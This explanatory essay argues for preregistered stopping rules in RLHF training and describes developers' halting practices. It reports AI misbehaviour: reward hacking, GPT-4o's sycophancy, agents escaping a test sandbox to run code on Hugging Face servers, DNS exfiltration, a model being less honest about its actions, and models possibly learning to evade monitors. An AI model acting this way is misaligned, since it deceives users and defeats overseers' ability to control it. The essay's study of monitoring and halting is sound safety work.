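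Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use a preregistration form in 90-minute sessions. The students used survey answers to predict depression in teenagers. One came to prefer a different way of filling in missing answers but kept to the registered one. Several needed reminders to commit to a definite choice, and the researchers think some would otherwise have tried two approaches and kept the one that looked better.

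When asked what they would do after a disappointing test result, three of the six students described going back to the test data in ways that could make the reported accuracy too high. Their answers show that the problem is real and that filling in a preregistration form doesn't make people understand its purpose. Five of the six saw benefits in preregistration, but with so few students and no comparison group, the study can't show how much it improves results.

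### The case against, and the replies

*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents the objections as a dialogue between two invented philosophers. One worries that preregistration would draw researchers to safe, predictable questions. He cites a study of how a language model transfers knowledge between languages, where the researchers could hardly have predicted which comparisons would be interesting. The other replies that such work can count as exploratory. This reply works well for RLHF, where a team can explore freely in pilot runs and register only the stopping rule for the run that matters.

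Another objection is that researchers can look at the data first and register only the predictions they already know will succeed. This is a serious problem in language research, where most papers use existing datasets. Søgaard and colleagues note that a clinical trial has an obvious deadline for registration, before the first patient receives treatment, and that language research has no equivalent. An RLHF run has a clear deadline, the first training step, because none of its results exist before then.

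A plan can also be too vague to rule anything out. A rule such as "stop if quality falls substantially" would let a team justify almost any decision. Specifying a number and an exact procedure solves most of this problem, but van Miltenburg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can foresee every situation or prevent deliberate fraud. For example, a dishonest team could register a plan for a run it had already finished.

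Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, argues that readers can assess a result without knowing what the researchers originally planned, as long as they have a good reason for the method, access to the data and code, and evidence that other reasonable methods give the same answer. On this view, an RLHF team could publish its logs and show when each plausible threshold would have ended the run.

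This would be an excellent check on a rule chosen afterwards, and Rubin concedes that preregistration can be useful when researchers don't provide such material. But the check helps only people who read the results after the run. A stopping rule has to be applied during training, because a later analysis can't end a run that should have stopped weeks earlier.

Rubin also defends optional stopping in some cases. If a researcher wants to know which of two things is better and keeps testing until the difference is significant, the result may favor either one, so stopping this way doesn't guarantee the conclusion the researcher prefers.

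That is correct, but an RLHF team would still halt far too many healthy runs. With 20 uncorrected tests on pooled data, the team would wrongly find a decline in about 12% of healthy runs (half of the 25% overall false-alarm rate), compared with 2.5% for a single test.

Rubin cites the Bayesian position that optional stopping does no harm if researchers use Bayesian tests. Suppose people prefer a policy's answers in 60 of 100 comparisons. This result is about 7.5 times as probable if the true preference rate is 60% as it is if the rate is 50%. The ratio is the same whether the team planned 100 comparisons or stopped there because the result looked good. Bayesian reasoning uses only this ratio and the prior, which is how likely each rate seemed beforehand, so the reason for stopping does not affect the conclusion.

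Much of the disagreement arises because people are asking different questions. The Bayesian calculation measures how strongly to believe that a policy has improved, while a false-alarm rate measures how often a rule will halt good runs, and a team may want both. The approaches also overlap, because the stake in an e-process with a fixed bet is this kind of ratio. Neither approach protects a team that changes the metric or the prior after seeing the results, or leaves out part of the data.

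### Tuning on pilot runs

A team needs data to choose a good threshold, and it can use them legitimately if it keeps the runs for choosing separate from the runs for testing:

1. Train several pilot policies, some of them well past the point where quality falls.
2. Try any signals, thresholds and values for patience on the pilot results.
3. Choose one rule and freeze it, together with the code that applies it.
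4. Start a new run with a new random seed and fresh evaluation questions.
5. Report what the rule did in that run, including any failure.

Bell and Kampman suggest that researchers who can't predict the best settings should register their method for finding them. For a stopping rule, that might mean choosing the threshold that loses the least quality on average over the pilots. Hofman and colleagues' form has two parts. Researchers complete the first before any training and the second before the final test, and the form has a space for changes to the original answers. An RLHF team could use the first part to name its signals and its method of choosing the threshold, and the second to record the threshold it chose.

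The pilot runs must be numerous and similar to the planned run. Hu and Tang used pilots to calibrate a rule for accepting new instructions, then compared it with keeping any version that scored better. The calibrated rule scored 2.1 points worse on average, although this could be due to chance. It did significantly worse on school mathematics, where the calibration came from a single pilot run.

If the frozen rule fails on the new run, the team can revise it, but that run then counts as another pilot, and the revised rule needs to be tested on a fresh run.

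Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, apply the same idea to studies that use a language model to label data. A researcher can reword the instructions until the model gives the desired result. Ordinary preregistration offers little protection, because anyone can try the model before registering. They propose that researchers tune their method on current models, register it with a precise description of which future models qualify, and run it on the first qualifying model released afterwards.

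The researchers tested the idea on two tasks with known answers. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were AI-generated. In the other, models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The second day had fewer in about half the pairs. The researchers tried 11 sets of instructions and settings on 20 models. They counted a set as a successful manipulation if a model using it labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

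Manipulations that worked on one model failed on the next 73.9% of the time for the reviews and 72.7% of the time for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then registered their own experiment in March 2026. Six of seven manipulations failed on Grok 4.20, the first qualifying model released afterwards.

Much of the diary result is due to chance. A model that guessed at random on 100 pairs would pick the second day at least 53 times about 31% of the time, so about 69% of these successes would fail to repeat. The result still supports testing a frozen method on something new, because the new test exposes results that came from chance. It is weaker evidence that manipulations depend on the particular model. Genuine effects in the diary task also carried over to the next model about as often as they held up in a repeat test on the same model.

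Thomas and colleagues argue that waiting for a newer model is no substitute for registration, because researchers could search again for a manipulation that works on the new model. At least one manipulation worked on four of the six models released after their registration. A team that waits until the main run is under way to choose its threshold could likewise search for one that gives the result it wants.

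A team also has more control over its next training run than over another company's next model, so it could start five runs, discard four and present the fifth as the test. Thomas and colleagues discuss a similar objection, that a researcher could secretly register many methods and report only one. They note that some registries block near-duplicates or eventually make every plan public. For RLHF, the simplest protection is to register that the first run started after the freeze will be the test, and to count that run even if the team abandons it.

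## What should the written rule contain, and what should follow a halt?

Once a team has tuned its limits on pilot runs, it has to write them down precisely enough for someone outside the team to apply. Clinical researchers have the most practice at this. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement* (Chan, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) lists 34 items that the plan for a randomised trial should cover. They include the plan's version and date, the reasoning behind the sample size, the treatment of missing data, and any guidelines for stopping early, along with who sees the interim results and who makes the final decision.

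The written plan for a study of language models needs further details. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a template that asks for the exact version of every model, the full text of every prompt, a procedure for malformed or refused answers, and the history of pilot tests. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of estimates to shift towards a number mentioned earlier. Across 2,430 combinations of models, prompts and other settings, the results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse.

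### A complete registration

The registration below is for an invented run that trains the customer-service model. All names and numbers are illustrative, and the last column shows how a team might justify its choices.

| Item | Registered text (all numbers illustrative) | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 1.0, posted to a public registry on 4 January at 10:00 UTC, before the first training step | Shows that no results existed yet |
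| Models | Starting model helpdesk-8b, version 2.1. Reward model helpdesk-rm, version 3.0. A hash identifies each file. | The pilot runs used the same two models |
| Length and checks | At most 1,000 steps, with a check after every 100. Training waits for the results. | In the pilots, faults took about 200 steps to do serious harm |
| KL budget | End the run at 60 nats from the starting model | Quality in the pilots peaked near 110 nats |
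| Independent measure | People compare the policy with the best checkpoint so far on 600 new questions. Halt if the policy wins 264 or fewer. It becomes the best checkpoint if it wins 318 or more. | An equally good policy would win 264 or fewer at about 0.2% of checks |
| Disagreement | Five reward models, four of them unused in training, score 1,000 answers. Halt if the variance of 106 or more exceeds a cutoff that 1% of the starting model's answers exceed. | The share reached 8% in pilots that were still improving. At 8%, a count of 106 or more occurs at about 0.2% of checks. |
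| Violations | Detector version 1.4 screens 500 answers for refunds the company doesn't offer, and two people read each flagged answer. Halt at 13 confirmed violations. | The company tolerates a rate of 1%, which gives 13 or more at about 0.2% of checks |
| Action | Any one limit halts the run. The team saves the current policy for study and restores the best checkpoint. | Missing a bad run costs more than a pause |
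| Authority | Only the head of evaluation, who doesn't manage the training team, may resume the run | Has no deadline that depends on the run |
| Missing or broken measurements | Training stays paused while the team repeats the measurement on the same policy. If it has no valid result within 48 hours, that counts as a halt. | Labellers can replace a batch in two days |
| Final test | People compare the best checkpoint with the starting model on 1,500 new questions | Gives a standard error of 1.3 percentage points |

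At the first check, the best checkpoint so far is the starting model. Each later check uses new questions, so a checkpoint can't keep an advantage from one lucky score. The policy must win 53% of the comparisons to become the best checkpoint. If people in fact prefer it only 48% of the time, it has less than a 1% chance of reaching 53%.

The limit of 264 wins would catch a serious decline quickly. A policy people prefer 42% of the time would trigger it at about 85% of checks, but one they prefer 45% of the time would trigger it at only a third. A larger sample at each check would catch mild declines sooner, though ten checks of this size already take 6,000 comparisons.

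The KL budget is deliberately well below the peak found in the pilots, because stopping too early costs less quality than stopping too late.

Two registered studies of reinforcement learning show the value of exact wording. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), the researchers predicted before 16 training runs whether a method would suppress reward hacking. They defined suppression as a hacking rate below 2% late in the run. Thirteen predictions held. In one of the other three runs, the rate ended at 2.19%, which the researchers reported as a miss, though they could have counted it as a success if their threshold had been only "little hacking".

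In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) trained a model to use unreliable software tools. A new training method raised the final success rate with all three random seeds, by an average of 5.1 percentage points, but it missed the registered criterion, which concerned the whole learning curve. An RLHF team also needs to name its decisive measure in advance. The study did not use human feedback or a threshold that ended a run.

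A broken measurement can look like a normal result. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, describes an apparent difference between two language models with a p-value of 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶, which would normally rule out chance. A limit on output length had caused the difference by silently cutting off the wordier model's replies. In the customer-service run, a similar limit could hide refund promises near the end of long answers. The team should therefore define a broken measurement beforehand, for example as any check in which more than 1% of answers are cut off or the detector misses a known violation.

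A missing result must not count as a pass. The plan in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a study of a monitor for AI agents, forbade calculating a rate from zero cases. This stopped the researchers from reporting 100% precision for a period in which the monitor raised no alarms.

Missing results are especially troublesome for rules that count bad results in a row. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, a rule made an AI agent answer after it had judged five search results in a row useless, and any judgment that the software couldn't read reset the count to zero. These resets did little harm there, but in training they could prevent a rule with a patience of two from ever halting the run if the detector failed at every other check.

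### Combining the signals

In the invented run, human comparisons, disagreement and violations each have about a 2% chance of raising a false alarm over ten checks. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%.

The chance that all three do so at some point in the run is 0.02³, or 0.0008%. The next table also shows how many bad runs each rule would catch if each signal alone caught 60% of them.

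| The run halts if | False alarms among harmless runs | Bad runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Any signal crosses its limit | 5.9% | 94% |
| At least two do | 0.12% | 65% |
| All three do | 0.0008% | 22% |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 runs are bad. Halting on any signal catches about 29 more of them than requiring two signals, but it also stops about 52 more harmless runs. Halting on any signal is the better choice if missing a bad run does more than about twice as much harm as a false alarm.

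Real signals are correlated because they measure the same policy, often through the same answers. If the policy learns to write longer answers, for example, the reward models may disagree more and the detector may wrongly flag more sentences, even if the answers are fine. If the three signals always raised false alarms together, every rule in the table would have a false-alarm rate of 2%. As with repeated checks, the rate for halting on any signal can't exceed 6%, however strong the correlation.

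Correlation between the signals has a more harmful effect on the share of bad runs caught. A fluent, false answer about how a product works could please the labellers, receive the same high score from every reward model and contain no refund promise. If the signals always missed the same runs, halting when any one of them was triggered would catch only 60% of bad runs. Pilot runs can show how often the signals miss the same faults, but only for the kinds of fault that occur in the pilots.

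### Amendments, deviations and overrides

People who write plans almost always fail to foresee something. *Comparing dream to reality* examined 27 preregistered psychology studies and found that all but two had departed from their plans. Only one disclosed every departure.

An amendment changes the plan for future checks. A deviation is a departure from the plan that has already happened, such as a check at step 420 instead of step 400. An override lets a run continue after its rule has halted it. Each needs a dated entry with the reason and the results the team had already seen. The old version of the plan must stay available.

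*What Does a Harness Repair?* allowed software changes if they left the inputs, scoring and test order the same, and if the researchers wrote a note and confirmed with a trial run that these had not changed. Any other change required a new registration. When an automatic check stopped because a file was missing, the researchers copied the file, verified its hash and repeated the check before reading any results.

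The plan also had a rule for a change of hardware. During the second study, the researchers' account ran out of money, which shut down the machine, and they had to continue on another processor. They repeated a consistency check, as the plan required. They also reran 900 earlier tests on each of three models and got identical outputs. In the fourth study, they failed to record certain hashes before the first test, so they presented all of that study's results as descriptive, including those meant to test registered predictions.

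*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* has 20 numbered amendments and six numbered deviations. Readers can see from the log that the researchers added one amendment after a prediction had failed, and can give that amendment less weight. The researchers kept the document themselves rather than with an outside registry, which makes the dates harder to verify. Neither study trained a model with RLHF, but an RLHF team could use the same kind of log.

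In the invented run, the team could make a limit stricter at any time by publishing a new version. Once training has begun, making a limit looser should count as an override, because it has the same effect. An entry might read:

> At step 600, reviewers confirmed 14 violations, and the limit is 13. Nine of these were promises of refunds that the company began to offer on Monday, so the correct count is five. The head of evaluation resumed the run at 15:20. Version 1.1 of the plan contains the new refund policy.

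The team must write this entry before the next check, because a good result at step 700 could make a poor reason for continuing look convincing.

Software can enforce a halt immediately and at any hour. It can also block a test from running in the wrong conditions. In *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?*, the program for the final test checked the hashes of the protocol, the model and the code before it read any outcome. The program would not start if a report or a record of a failed attempt already existed, so the researchers couldn't simply repeat the test after a disappointing result.

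*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* also compared stating a rule in the prompt with enforcing it in software. When the rule about five useless results appeared only in the prompt, two of four open-weight models partly followed it and the other two did not. When software enforced the rule, all four stopped as intended. This is evidence about language models, not engineers, who have different reasons for ignoring a rule.

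Software should halt the run, but a named person should decide whether it resumes, because a person can know about changes that software can't detect, such as a new refund policy. If that person is away, training stays halted. If training instead continues until someone confirms the halt, a bad run can go on whenever people are busy or reluctant.

Slowing a run down is a poor compromise. Zhang and colleagues gave declining jobs lower priority in a simulated cluster instead of ending them. Those jobs stayed in the system, and the average job took 2.2 times as long as with ordinary scheduling.

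### Returning to an earlier checkpoint

After a halt, the team may want to repeat the measurement on fresh answers to help find the cause. The plan must state whether a good second result lifts the halt. If it does, the policy has to cross the limit twice for the halt to stand, so a limit that catches 60% of bad policies at one check would catch only 36%.

After a real halt, the option that requires the least work is to restore the best checkpoint. If it passes the final test, the team can use it and end the project. Training it further against the same reward model is riskier, because the reward model still has the flaw that the policy exploited.

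Continuing to train the damaged policy is usually worse than restarting from a checkpoint saved before the damage. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which used automatically checked rewards to train models to answer questions about charts, reports that reward hacking could cause a sudden collapse from which the policy never recovered. The team should still save the damaged policy, because its answers can be used to test detectors and reward models.

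### Collecting new comparisons

If the team wants to keep improving the policy, it can collect human comparisons of the policy's current answers and fit a new reward model to them. These comparisons include the kinds of answer that the old reward model misjudged.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four rounds of this process. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better of each pair. The researchers fitted a small reward model to these choices, then trained a policy with 410 million parameters against it for 6,000 steps. They ran almost every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

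The researchers compared ways of using the earlier rounds:

- **Comparisons:** Fitting each new reward model to all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results. Mixing comparisons from several rounds while keeping the total at 1,000 worked less well, so the amount of data seems to matter most.
- **Reward models:** Averaging the scores or the weights of successive reward models brought no clear benefit over using the latest one, although ensembles did better when the reward models were larger.
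- **Starting point:** Returning to the original starting model in every round was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round overoptimised again in round two, and their average gold score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four.

In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model kept positive scores even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

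These results support collecting new comparisons and keeping the old ones, but they are weaker evidence that a team must always return to the original model. Every round ran for all 6,000 steps, so the continuing policies were often badly overoptimised when the next round began. A team that halts early and restores a good checkpoint has a better starting point, and Wolf and colleagues stress early stopping when a policy continues from an earlier round. The models were also small, and the simulated labels can't show how human labellers would respond to unusual answers.

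### Changing the reward

A team can also change how the policy earns its reward and start again. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, limit how much the policy can gain from very high scores. They replace the score with the reward model's estimate of the probability that people would prefer the policy's answer to a reference answer to the same question. They calculate this probability from the difference between the two scores, using the same formula that Bai and colleagues checked against human comparisons. If the reference answer scores 2 points, an answer that scores 3 earns a reward of 0.73, one that scores 6 earns 0.98, and one that scores 10 earns 0.9997. The policy therefore gains a lot by beating the reference answer but almost nothing by raising its score from 6 to 10, where a high score is more likely to reflect an error.

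Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare its answers with the starting model's. The next table gives the win rates, adjusted for answer length, after one pass through the training questions and at the best checkpoint.

| Reward | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| One reward model made by averaging the weights of five | 60.7% | 70.0% |
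| Fu and colleagues' method | 70.8% | 69.4% |

The method made a very large difference at the end of training but none at the peak, so a team with a perfect stopping rule would have gained nothing from it. In practice, teams halt late or miss a check, and the method then helps because quality stays high for longer. The researchers describe this as a wider window for early stopping, and the policy still performed well after a second pass through the questions. They still consider reward hacking "ultimately unavoidable" if training goes on long enough, so the method doesn't replace a stopping rule.

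Other changes target the fault that caused the halt. *IR³* (2026) divides the reward into a part that reflects real quality and a part that reflects hacking. A team can then train on the first part alone, subtract the second as a penalty, or set a limit on the second and increase the penalty whenever the policy exceeds it. All three options depend on dividing the reward correctly. For example, if length sometimes helps readers, treating its whole effect on the reward as hacking would make the answers too short.

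*Chart-RVR* describes simpler repairs. Its models had padded their reasoning with blank lines to earn a reward for length, so the researchers gave no reward for text with more than five line breaks in a row. They also gave half of the length reward at 100 tokens so that models could gradually learn to write more.

A repaired reward can still fail in a longer run. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tested repaired rewards in simulations of traffic, blood-sugar control and a pandemic, without language models. Policies trained from scratch on these rewards performed almost as well as possible, but in the blood-sugar task performance deteriorated when training lasted much longer than it had during the repair. The paper recommends training a new policy for the same number of steps as in the repair, which would also be a sensible first limit for an RLHF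 run.

### Why a resumed run needs a new registration

If a halt came from a faulty measurement and the team changes nothing about the policy or the reward, an override entry is enough to restart the run. Any other restart needs a new registration, because the old KL budget, disagreement cutoff and expected peak came from pilot runs with the old reward model and no longer fit. If the run starts from a restored checkpoint, the registration also needs to state whether the KL budget is measured from that checkpoint or from the original starting model.

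After a halt, the team has also seen how the run behaves, so if it could restart under the old document and adjust the limits as it went, it would be choosing thresholds based on the results. Clinical researchers treat a serious halt similarly. In *Protocol*, the published plan for a trial of the sedative dexmedetomidine in surgical patients, a death related to the drug stops the study, and the researchers need new approval from the ethics committee to restart it.

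The new registration should list every earlier attempt and why it ended. Suppose a flaw in the reward survives each attempted repair, and the combined rule halts 94% of the resulting bad runs. One bad run has a 6% chance of finishing without a halt, but if the team keeps restarting, the chance that at least one of five finishes is about 27%. Someone who saw only the run that finished would think it had passed a strict test on the first attempt.

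## Do AI developers halt training by rules fixed in advance?

A company can follow a stopping rule without publishing it, so outsiders know only what developers disclose. Recipes for open models sometimes give exact details. For example, one stage of Rufus-Air's training ended at a limit of 90 steps, and its developers kept the best-scoring checkpoint from another stage.

OpenAI's documents from 2025 and 2026 describe several ways to halt a training run or hold back a finished model. The most definite rules concern security breaches by models in training, while decisions about the quality and honesty of answers depend mostly on human judgement. A search of them found no preregistered stopping rule for overoptimisation in a production run. OpenAI may have one that it hasn't published, and Anthropic, Google and other developers may work differently.

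### The sycophancy episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review.

GPT-4o's reinforcement learning combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

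| Evidence before the launch | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off |
| A specific test for sycophancy | Not part of the launch process |

OpenAI launched the update because it had done well with users, and later called this the wrong decision. It completed the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

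The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because it was not independent of training. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had made such ratings part of the reward. The experts' impressions were probably more independent, since OpenAI gives no indication that training rewarded the model for pleasing them.

This was a decision to release a model, but the same thing can happen during training. If a rule doesn't specify what to do when signals conflict, the people in charge can trust the favourable numbers and discount the warning.

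A rule that let any one signal block the launch would have prevented the mistake if the team had first defined what counted as an objection, such as three of ten testers independently reporting a change for the worse. A rule based only on the automated tests and the A/B test would have approved the update. Whether the stricter rule would be worth its false alarms depends on how often testers object to good updates, which OpenAI does not report.

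OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests and making problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality grounds for blocking a launch. It committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence alone if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. The policy gives testers' doubts more weight but sets no threshold, so someone must still decide how much doubt is enough to block a launch.

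In autumn 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to press ahead with tasks without asking permission (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). Because the formal tests gave poor results this time, the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do if a model again scored well but made testers uneasy.

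### Security alerts that pause training

OpenAI published its most definite rule for halting training after a security failure in July 2026. In that failure, agents based on an internal research model escaped from the isolated environment of a cybersecurity test and ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running during the test.

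In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. These runs include training agents to use software tools, so they are related to RLHF but go well beyond rewarding pleasant answers. The document's rule for what should happen after a serious alert has all six parts of a usable stopping rule.

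| Part | OpenAI's rule |
|---|---|
| Signal | Alerts from a system that monitors the model's internal activity, reasoning and actions |
| Threshold | A likely violation of a critical security boundary |
| Schedule of checks | Continuous, starting with detectors that run on every token |
| Patience | One alert |
| Action | Pause the activity |
| Power to overrule | The safety, security and research teams, if they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

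The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, because a pause follows if the teams are still unsure after 30 minutes. Its wording weakens it, since "likely" and "critical" are open to interpretation, "the activity" may mean one job rather than the whole run, and OpenAI only expects the teams to pause. The research team also helps judge whether the alert is false, though it may have the most to lose from a pause.

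A rule that acts on a single alert needs an extremely low false-positive rate. Suppose a run involves 100,000 agent sessions a day. If the system wrongly raises a top-priority alert in one session in a million, the teams would get a false alarm about every ten days. At one in 10,000, they would get ten a day. Mowshowitz's commentary on the August pause quotes a warning from an OpenAI employee who posts as roon that people stop looking at alerts when too many are false or minor.

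In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an argument about risk backed by evidence, as in aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes how the guidelines would halt a run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Senior leaders also review the safety case, after another member of staff has written a report looking for flaws in it, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice.

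The automatic pause protects against everyone missing an alert. It protects less well against bad judgement, because acknowledging an alert is much easier than showing that it is false. The vetoes can guard against bad judgement, but less well if all the reviewers rely on the same documents and overlook the same problem.

OpenAI has also built software to carry out a halt. Its *Control Room* describes a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Every research job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks whether that job may continue before producing more output (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). A monitoring system can itself order the job to stop. Reinforcement learning needs a constant supply of new outputs, so cutting them off also stops the training. If Control Room breaks down, it refuses all requests, much as a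 good stopping rule pauses training when a measurement is missing. The system makes a halt fast and hard to evade, but people still have to decide which results should trigger one.

### Monitoring reinforcement learning runs

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the monitoring system in more detail. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system covers all frontier reinforcement learning runs. When the system finds evidence of a problem that may require action, it alerts people, who investigate and decide what to do, so an alert doesn't necessarily end the run.

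For these runs, a language model reviews an agent's recent reasoning and actions at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to save space. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. A single turn can be very long, so checking only at the end of turns could leave long gaps between reviews.

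OpenAI tested the system by replaying the recorded activity from July. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents' first escape and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to that incident. A team that fits a stopping rule to a past run has the same problem.

A new incident in September provided a better test. A model in training used DNS queries, which computers send to look up internet addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Diario TI reports that OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its frontier models while it strengthened the isolation. According to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила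 систему Control Room*, this was the second pause in three months, and training resumed on 1 October. The incident shows that the monitors can catch a new breach, but not how many they miss.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) says the company also tracks flags for misaligned behaviour across training steps. These flags are closer to the violation counts that an RLHF team could use in a stopping rule, and they inform decisions about "whether to continue, modify, or pause a run". OpenAI does not give a number of flags that would require any of these decisions. If the share of flagged outputs rose from 0.1% to 0.3%, the team could pause the run, change the reward or carry on, and outsiders could not tell whether it had planned that response.

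One of the September guidelines does call for thresholds. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set specific levels that block further progress. Such a threshold would mainly help keep other measurements reliable, since a model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Its behaviour in ordinary use can also be better than in tests. OpenAI found that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests.

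Removing flagged outputs from the training data could train the policy to avoid detection, because the only misbehaviour left in the data would be undetected. Daniel Kokotajlo, in an exchange that Mowshowitz quotes, asked whether OpenAI does this by shutting down an agent that misbehaves and continuing the run without that agent's record. Micah Carroll of OpenAI replied that many details still needed work but that the company was trying to be careful. Repeatedly restarting a run until no alert appears might also create pressure to avoid detection, though pausing it doesn't by itself.

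Anthropic also rewound the training of its Mythos model after a serious alignment mistake, according to Mowshowitz's account of the company's risk report. This resembles restoring an earlier checkpoint after a halt, but it isn't evidence that a threshold set in advance prompted the decision.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

AI companies' safety frameworks contain thresholds fixed in advance, but these concern what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "Critical" level for skill at cyberattacks. In August 2026, the company had preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have reached that level. OpenAI required stricter security and monitoring, and paused many Astra jobs until they could move to safer environments. Other Astra training continued.

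OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as defined in a California law on frontier AI and systemic risks as defined in the EU's AI Act. A customer-service model that has learned to flatter everyone would be badly overoptimised but far below a threshold for cyberattacks. A model that is very good at finding software flaws could cross that threshold while its answers were still improving.

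The two kinds of measurement can move in opposite directions. Ackermann and colleagues' model lost nearly all its ability to solve mathematics problems as it learned to exploit its judge. On a test of dangerous capabilities, the damaged policy might well have appeared safer than the good one. A developer therefore needs a separate stopping rule for overoptimisation, even if its safety framework is strict.

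### Should developers publish their stopping rules?

The best argument for publishing stopping rules is accountability. After the August pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". Outsiders can see from this why the company was concerned, but not whether it stopped at a level it had chosen beforehand, or should have stopped sooner. Commentators argued about motives instead. The security researcher Joshua Saxe, for example, saw the pause as self-interest, since nobody wants to train models that keep breaking out of their environments. With a published, dated rule, people could at least check whether the company had kept its word.

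Published rules would also let people compare developers. If one company halts at 13 confirmed violations in 500 outputs and another at 50, a run that finishes without a halt means something different at each. The comparison would still require similar detectors and definitions of a violation.

Shared rules could also reduce the disadvantage of being cautious. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by the site ai-today.org, summarises OpenAI's argument that a company that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors. If several companies had to meet the same standard before proceeding, each would know what its rivals had to do. The proposal concerns limits on increasingly capable models and does not specify an exact threshold.

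OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the models it covers, and reports that its new security measures caused great expense and delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of investigating the Hugging Face incident alone at $4 million to $15 million. A company that has publicly promised to halt at a certain threshold can't avoid such expense and delay when a deadline is close, which gives the public a reason to want the promise and the company a reason not to make it.

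Companies also have reasons to keep their stopping rules secret. Publishing a full rule could reveal the length of a run, the design of the reward and the faults the developer's detectors look for. Competitors could use some of this information. Future models might also learn about the detectors if the rule ended up in their training data, though a developer can publish a limit on violations without publishing the detector's full instructions.

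The need for judgement is a stronger objection to relying on a fixed rule than to publishing one, because a rule can limit people's power to continue a run while leaving them free to halt it for an unlisted reason. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that appeared when employees used a new long-running model. The existing tests had not captured these failures, so a rule based on those tests could not have caught them. OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from what it had learned, and then restored limited access. The sycophancy episode is a reason to want both a fixed rule and human judgement, because the experts noticed something that the tests missed and the company went ahead anyway.

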